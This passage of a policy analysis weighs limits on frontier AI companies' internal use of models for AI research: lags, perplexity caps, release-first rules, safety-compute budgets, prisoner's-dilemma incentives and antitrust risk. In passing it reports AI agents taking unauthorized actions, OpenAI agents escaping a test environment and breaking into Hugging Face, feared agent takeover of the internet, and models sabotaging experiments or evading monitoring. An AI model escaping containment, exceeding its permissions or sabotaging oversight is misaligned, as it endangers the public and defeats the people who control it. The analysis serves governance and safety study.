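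A limit on internal use could end suddenly, for example if a court struck it down, but catching up would be harder than after a limit on the size of training runs. When a limit on training runs ends, a company can start a large one the next day and soon have a much better model. Regaining its best model for internal use only makes a company's research faster, and it still has to make all the progress it missed.

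The earlier toy model, in which each year's worth of progress doubles research speed, shows the difference. Under a two-year capability freeze, the company keeps its old pace and takes eight quarters to make two years of progress, instead of the 4.9 it would have needed without the freeze. When the freeze ends, research speed immediately quadruples. The company then needs two more quarters to reach the model's last level, the same as it would have needed from that point without a freeze, so it gets there 3.1 quarters late. But people who have watched two years of steady progress then have about six months before the company reaches that level. A nine-month lag produces a smaller jump because the permitted models keep improving. If the lag ended after two years, research speed would rise about 2.4-fold.

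The toy model leaves out chips, which accumulate if sales continue. In Gan's model of a takeoff, a company that halves the share of its compute going to capability research finishes 7.5 months late if its total compute stays constant, but only 4.1 months late if its compute doubles every six months. After a freeze, a company would also resume using its best model for research with far more chips than before.

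*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that stopping and restarting too early could leave people with no more time in the critical period than if they had never stopped, or even less. It recommends restrictions that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a set rate. The same approach would work at the end of a freeze. If the government raised the permitted level in several steps, research would speed up gradually and officials could stop raising it if something went wrong.

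### Limits on pretraining and the shift to other methods

A company can also respond to a limit by putting more effort into methods the limit doesn't cover. A proposal to restrict pretraining is the clearest example. Pachocki suggested in the November 2026 article on OpenAI's loss record that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that they not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that further transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

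Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December, publishing the company's own loss curve and calling Pachocki's article valuable. But Kaplan also saw two ways companies could keep advancing if the limit covered only pretraining. As Lorica summarises them, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find better ways to train.

The first could be a large loophole. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. Epoch AI describes a similar problem with rules based on training compute. Pretraining accounted for 90–99% of that compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily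 on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, which such rules often leave out.

A rule that pushed developers towards more reinforcement learning could slow them down and still make their models less safe. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour than pretraining. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped using its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks.

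Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high enough to look harmless. Companies are also hard to compare, because perplexity is usually averaged per token and Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4, the loss per token is 1.4 for the model that treats the word as one token and 0.7 for the one that splits it in two. Davidmanheim points out that a naive comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other pacing rules.

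The second loophole, finding better training methods, matters more for internal use. Research continues while a pretraining run is delayed, which is why the six-week delay in Lifland's simulation gained only days. Amodei's waiting period would at least keep the newest model out of that research. Kaplan suggests that developers track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and thinks these measures could support the waiting period. The two limits complement each other because a waiting period makes new methods harder to find and a pretraining limit restricts what a company can do with them.

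A limit on internal use also has loopholes. The company could run more copies of an older model or let each copy think for longer. It could also train the older model on Heron's answers, which would give researchers much of Heron's ability. Wang's rule would cover this, but a nine-month lag might not if the law counted the improved version as an update to the older model.

### Research with rented models

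Heron goes on sale on 1 September 2027, but under a nine-month lag its maker can't use it for AI research until 3 February 2028. For those 155 days, customers could use Heron for research that the law forbids its maker to do with it. Amodei's wait creates no such gap in this example because it ends by 1 August, before the sale. So the problem mainly affects the longer limits, which would also slow a takeoff most.

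Another frontier company would be the customer best placed to exploit this gap. If the law restricted only each developer's use of its own models, two companies could rent each other's newest models and continue much as before. They would slow down a little, since neither would want to show the other its code. Amodei's wording would prevent this if a court read it literally, because it covers anyone's use of a new model to improve future frontier models.

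This is one reason to apply the same limit inside and outside the company. Another is that a model can be dangerous in either place. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. But restrictions have often applied only to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives two examples from 2026: Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and the US government used export controls to delay the deployment of Claude Fable.

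A uniform limit would be harder to enforce because it would require detecting AI research in the requests of millions of customers, rather than checking the records of a few developers. The boundary between research and ordinary programming would be no clearer. Universities and start-ups would also lose access to the best models for harmless projects. Exempting customers who rent little compute would avoid much of both problems, because improving a frontier model usually takes a lot of compute. But a uniform limit could not cover models with downloadable weights, since their developers can't see how people use them.

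### Patel's release-first rule

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes an amendment to Amodei's waiting period. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release, but the 90 days would start only at release. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for internal AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public.

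Patel's rule is much stricter than Amodei's, which starts a 90-day wait when a model is ready for internal use. Under Amodei's rule, Heron could start AI research on 1 August at the latest. Under Patel's, it would have to wait until 30 November, eight weeks after Osprey's pretraining begins. The company could shorten the delay by releasing Heron earlier, so Patel's rule encourages quick releases. The public would get access sooner, but the company would be tempted to rush its safeguards.

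Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. As progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that does nothing for AI research, such as building interfaces, arranging secure access with cloud companies and training the model to make slides. If new models start replacing office workers, each release may bring a political backlash. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence also has less reason to care about this year's revenue.

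Patel claims that the rule would help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments, prevent one company from gaining too much power, and weaken the race between companies. The case for transparency is strong. Under the rule, a company could not use a secret model to help build the next one. This would close the gap that the Whitesides bill leaves for models a company never submits for testing.

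The benefit for alignment is less certain. Users would find failures a company's testers had missed, and the company could fix them before the model worked on its successor. But Patel also suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, in which case customers would never test them on the work the rule is about. A model might behave well in millions of ordinary conversations and still sabotage an experiment when thousands of copies have access to the company's training code.

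One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get past their refusals and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards enough to release a model has even less reason to let that model build a more powerful one. He thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before using a model for self-improvement.

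That holds for misalignment and for monitoring, but not entirely for misuse. A company can vet its researchers and record what they do, whereas a public model has to resist misuse by anyone with an account. A model that obeyed every instruction could be fairly safe if only 50 trusted employees used it, but disastrous if sold to the public. Selling a version with extra safeguards, as in the Mythos and Fable example, would partly solve this, but the company would still have to show that results from that version are evidence about the one its researchers use.

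Releasing a model would also help rivals. Patel's suggested refusals are meant to stop foreign developers from using an American model for AI research while American companies wait. They would not stop distillation, because a rival could still train its own model on the American model's answers about mathematics or ordinary programming. Whether this counts against the rule depends partly on who catches up. Patel wants to prevent one company from gaining overwhelming power, so he has reason to welcome other American companies catching up with the leader, but the same release could shrink the American lead over China.

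### Safety work paid for by customers

Gan instead asks how far a company could reduce the risk while capabilities advanced on schedule. In the reference case, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The takeoff, from an Automated Coder to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, takes 18 months. The probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, is 75%.

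At each moment, the monthly hazard is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the hazard from spending time at a given level of capability, *k* is the hazard from each further step, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later hazard. If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

A regulator may take compute from customers as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. With a constant safety share, this limit allows an increase from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to the 51% mentioned earlier. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and returns to 5% by the middle of the capability range. Early safety work is better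 because the knowledge it produces reduces nearly all the later danger, and because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

The same effect lowers the risk from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Safety work removes nearly half of the total hazard in both cases, reducing it from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

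That half comes largely from the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan set the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and took both percentages from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Half of the learning in the reference case needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share makes learning only about a fifth faster.

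The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a variant where the danger continues afterward, the fixed-share rule Gan selects for the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model includes only one company, which has no aims of its own and obeys the rule, and a regulator who can see how the company uses its compute. Gan presents the results as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates.

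Slowing capability research adds almost nothing at the small budget but matters more when customers can give up more. The table shows the lowest risk Gan found at each of three budgets, from a starting risk of 75% and assuming that customers can use all the compute that capability research frees when the takeoff ends.

| Value of services customers may lose | Extra safety compute comes only from customers | It may also come from capability research |
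|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research also depends on how much the research already uses. Above a share of about 64%, taking it from research is cheaper even at the small budget. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that the extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. So the main result, in which customers give up the compute and capability work does not slow, may not apply to one of the companies a government would most want to regulate.

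In Gan's model, slower research gives people more time to learn about safety, but it also means more months at each dangerous level of capability. If people learned nothing during the delay, moving compute from capability research to safety would increase the risk. A limit on internal use is therefore useful only if the company can still learn in that time.

### The exemption for safety research

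This is the main argument for letting a new model do safety research while it waits. Under a nine-month lag with such an exemption, Heron's agents could work on safety for 276 days before they were allowed to do capability research. They could test Osprey, look for security holes or try to get results like those of Chen and colleagues' agents. The company would also give up little by assigning them to safety, since it would not yet be allowed to use them for capability research.

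The drawback is that some safety research also makes models more capable, and nobody has measured by how much. The next table applies the one-fifth spillover implied by Lifland and colleagues' simulation to a company that gets half its research labour from Heron and half from people and older models, with λ = 0.5.

| What Heron does during the wait | Labour that advances capabilities | Speed of capability progress |
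|---|---|---|
| Capability research, with no limit | 100 | 100% |
| No research | 50 | 71% |
| Only safety research | 60 | 77% |
| Half safety research, half capability research labelled as safety | 80 | 89% |

The exemption cancels a little under a quarter of the slowdown if the company is honest, and more than 60% if half the work is mislabelled. Losing the smaller share seems worthwhile in exchange for nine months of safety work by the best available model, but the exemption could defeat much of the law's purpose if auditors can't tell the two kinds of research apart.

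Gan's results suggest that regulators should study whether safety work also advances capabilities before they try to measure how productive safety research is. Gan compared fixed rules across 13 possible safety technologies, in only some of which safety work had this effect. At the small budget, with customers able to use all the freed compute, the chosen rule could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best rule for the true technology. Knowing in advance whether safety work advanced capabilities would remove that added risk, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

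A government could start with a narrower exemption. Red-teaming, monitoring and security work mostly examine or protect an existing model, so they probably add little to the next one. Research on new training methods is more likely to improve capabilities along with safety, and disguised capability work would be hardest to spot there. A company could let Heron do red-teaming, monitoring and security work from the start, and ask an auditor to approve research on training methods on condition that the company published the results. This would slow some useful alignment research, including work like Chen and colleagues'.

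## Competition between developers and voluntary restraint

A company that thinks a slower takeoff would be safer could limit its own internal use of AI for AI research without waiting for a law. Whether it will do so depends largely on how much it would lose by holding back while its rivals carry on.

### What a company gains by automating research

The most obvious gain from automating research is cheaper labour. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the same study earned $150. Automation also helps with secrecy, because a company can keep the methods its agents discover to itself, at least until staff leave or spies steal them. Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors when it redacted METR's report.

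The lead also grows as research speeds up. In the earlier toy model, each year's worth of progress doubles research speed. Suppose two companies follow that path one quarter apart. After the leader's first quarter, it is ahead by 0.25 years' worth of progress. After its seventh, it is ahead by about 2.1 years' worth, although its rival is still three months behind. A leader that slows down for a quarter therefore loses a larger lead the later it does so, unless its rivals depend on copying it and can't use the time.

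A company can sell a model while trying to restrict who uses it for AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had secretly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for such research. The company reversed the policy after outside researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### A game with two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

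Suppose two equal companies share a market worth 10 points of profit. Each decides whether to automate its research fully or to limit its internal use of AI. If they make the same choice, they get 5 points each, but if only one automates, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company that automates also causes accidents that cost it 1 point and its rival 2, for example by frightening customers away from the whole industry.

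| | B limits internal use | B automates fully |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits internal use** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 8 |
| **A automates fully** | A gets 8, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B limits its use of AI for research, company A gets 8 points by automating its own research and 5 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 points by automating and −1 by holding back. A therefore gains 3 points by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and get 2 points each, though they would have gotten 5 each if both had held back. The numbers are invented, but automating remains each company's better choice as long as it gains more in the market (4 points here) than it loses from its own accidents.

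A company therefore holds back, whatever its rival does, if its own accidents cost it more than 4 points. Liability could raise the cost above that level by making the company pay for harm to the public. Compensating only its rival would not be enough here, because the company's total cost would be 3 points.

A common rule backed by a fine works in much the same way. The expected fine has to exceed the 3 points a company gains by automating. If auditors catch 30% of violations, the fine has to be more than 10 points, the value of the entire market. Better auditing would allow a smaller fine.

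Companies also meet repeatedly. Suppose they choose again every quarter, and each holds back until the other breaks the agreement, after which both automate for good. A cheater gains 3 points in the first quarter and loses 3 in every later one. If δ is the probability that the race is still open in the next quarter, cheating does not pay as long as

3 ≤ 3 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)

which means δ has to be at least 50%. But if cheating takes a year to discover, the cheater collects the extra 3 points for four quarters, and δ has to be at least 84%. Verification makes restraint easier to sustain by shortening that period. A fast takeoff makes it harder, because a few months of cheating might win a lead that the other company could never close.

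The first version assumes that a second company's automation adds to the damage, which might not be true of a catastrophe. If each company instead loses 5 points whether one or both automate, automating alone gives 4 points, less than the 5 from joint restraint. But a company whose rival automates still prefers to automate, since it gets 0 instead of −4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each company is willing to hold back if it is confident that the other will, so reliable verification might be enough without fines.

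The game the companies are in depends partly on how likely their leaders think a catastrophe is. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A chief executive who agreed, and who thought restraint by all companies would remove most of that risk, would be in something like the stag hunt.

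### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter of 28 July 2026 suggests that many employees want joint restraint to be possible. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that could slow "automated AI development" if necessary.

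The signatories did not ask any company to slow down then, and they proposed no limit on internal use or date for introducing one. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, thought the wording played down the danger. But the cautious wording probably helped attract senior signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

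OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed it, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. These figures don't show what the other employees thought, and signing didn't commit anyone to slower research. The letter is therefore much better evidence of what some insiders want than of what their employers would do.

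### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. The reasons were recursive self-improvement and a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

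Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

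In the game, evaluators could verify whether a company was keeping an agreement, but their presence alone gives the company no reason to make one. The second step would provide the common rule.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes Altman as welcoming a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements". OpenAI then called for international technical standards led by the United States on 21 September, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction "correct" but thought the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

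Two objections make this agreement less impressive. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but without audits its rivals can't tell whether it is restraining itself. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could protect the leading company, even if Amodei's concern was sincere.

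### What companies have given up on their own

If companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they should make concessions alone only when these put them at little competitive disadvantage, and make larger ones only together. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 mostly fits this. In February, it dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety research. Semafor quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

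Anthropic unilaterally adopted the 14-day wait that Amodei announced on 30 November, while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. By the earlier estimate from Kwa's figures, research without the newest model would have been about 20% slower, so Anthropic would lose roughly three days of research per wait, which is a real but small sacrifice. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The policy is little evidence of how much lead the company would give up unless it does so, or keeps to the wait while a rival is overtaking it.

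Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't satisfactory by then. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic loses less than six weeks of its lead if research continues, and in Lifland's simulation, a delay of this kind amounted to only two or three days.

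The transfer of staff may have been a bigger sacrifice. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work such as alignment. The company says the delay also helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic benefits from better security whatever its rivals do, so it might have done some of this work even if it had no wish to slow the industry.

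Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. If customers and investors reward caution, the payoff from restraint is higher than in the game. Amodei makes a similar argument about recruitment, which he calls "Race to the Top". He says that when new staff say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, competitors become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Candidates may also praise a practice just to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate its value.

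Accidents have prompted larger interruptions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links Anthropic's training pause to two incidents reported in July. According to Axios, the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is closer to a limit on internal use. One of the models involved was an unreleased research prototype, more capable than OpenAI's newest public model. In a statement that Nolan quotes, OpenAI said the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. These statements confirm that OpenAI gave up a strong internal model and some training time. They don't show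 how much either loss slowed its research, and its researchers presumably still had other models.

These interruptions are consistent with accidents doing serious harm to the company involved. After a break-in, a company has to fix its systems, answer to the authorities and reassure its customers, so it may pause even if no rival does. This does not show that it would pause before an accident, when the benefits of pausing are less certain.

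### The antitrust suit and the waiver

A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk that a unilateral one largely avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under it, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, which reduces the value of a paid subscription. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times the harm they can prove).

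The plaintiffs' complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The essay said that certain safety conversations between companies would need a "narrow waiver" from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said that the company had spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

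A court could find that executives who publicly support the same idea have not agreed to do anything. Lehane's remark shows that the companies have been in contact, but talking about safety is not necessarily agreeing on pace. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A limit imposed by law would therefore avoid much of the antitrust problem.

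People debating a waiver sometimes mean different things by it. Mills describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Sharing information about threats might reduce accidents, but only the broad exemption would let companies agree to limit their internal use. It would also give them the most room to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

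Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may well be true of shared tests and security standards, but an agreement among the leading companies to slow their research is much closer to what the law forbids.

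### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

A rule for American companies would solve their dilemma with one another but would not cover China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In the game, his argument amounts to the claim that one player will automate regardless, so the other must too.

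In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks how much it would weaken the United States' strategic position. By pacing, Parrack means something milder than the pause Bessent rejects. Companies would keep deploying AI but run research below maximum speed, perhaps under a cap on research compute.

Parrack mainly argues that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that would take years to erase, while its research lead is only a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so with equally capable models the American company would do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore give up some speed and still keep pace. The United States could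 also run far more AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

Slowing down might also set developers back less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. It would also leave time to secure models and research secrets, which China could otherwise steal, erasing much of the American lead overnight.

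Parrack lists three objections. China might pool its compute while American companies can't, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first is a serious problem for a strict cap. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and an American company has a fifth of the American total, or 1.8 units. Under Larsen and Dean's 20% cap, the company could use 0.36 units for research. A single Chinese project that used half of China's compute would have 0.5 units.

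Without pooling, an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival would still have 1.4 times as much research compute under that cap if the rival spent half its compute on research. But if export controls failed and the advantage fell below 2.5-fold, the American company would have less research compute than the rival. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls in place while pursuing a safety agreement with China.

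The risk of losing the lead by accident depends on the size of the lead. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a larger gap of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Because these companies also have unreleased models, the true gap is wider than a comparison of public models suggests.

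Waiting periods would use up this lead differently from a compute cap. If Chinese developers were three months behind and used their best models immediately, a 90-day wait would leave researchers in both countries with roughly equal models. With a nine-month wait, American researchers would be using models nine months behind the frontier, about six months behind those used by Chinese researchers. American companies could partly make up for this with more compute, and a slower American frontier would leave Chinese developers less to copy. But the longer the wait, the more the United States would need either a large compute advantage or a similar limit in China.
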